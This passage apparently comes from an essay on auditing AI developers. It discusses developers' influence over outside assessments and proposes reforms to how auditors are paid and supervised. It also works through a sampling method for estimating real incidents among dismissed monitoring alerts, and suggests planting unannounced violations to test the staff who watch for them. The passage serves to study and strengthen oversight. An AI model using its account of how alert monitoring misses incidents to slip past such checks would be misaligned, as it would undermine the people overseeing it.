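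Brundage and colleagues note that developers can now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, a body to supervise auditors, and new ways of paying them. The Gujarat trial supports changing how auditors are paid, although factory emissions are much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

To check a developer's incident count, the auditor should sample the alerts that staff dismissed as well as the incidents they reported. Suppose staff dismissed 2,000 alerts in a year, and the auditor finds six real incidents in a random sample of 300. Staff then probably dismissed about 40 real incidents in all, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 85. The sample cannot include incidents that set off no alert, so the auditor would also have to plant violations without warning the staff who watch for them.
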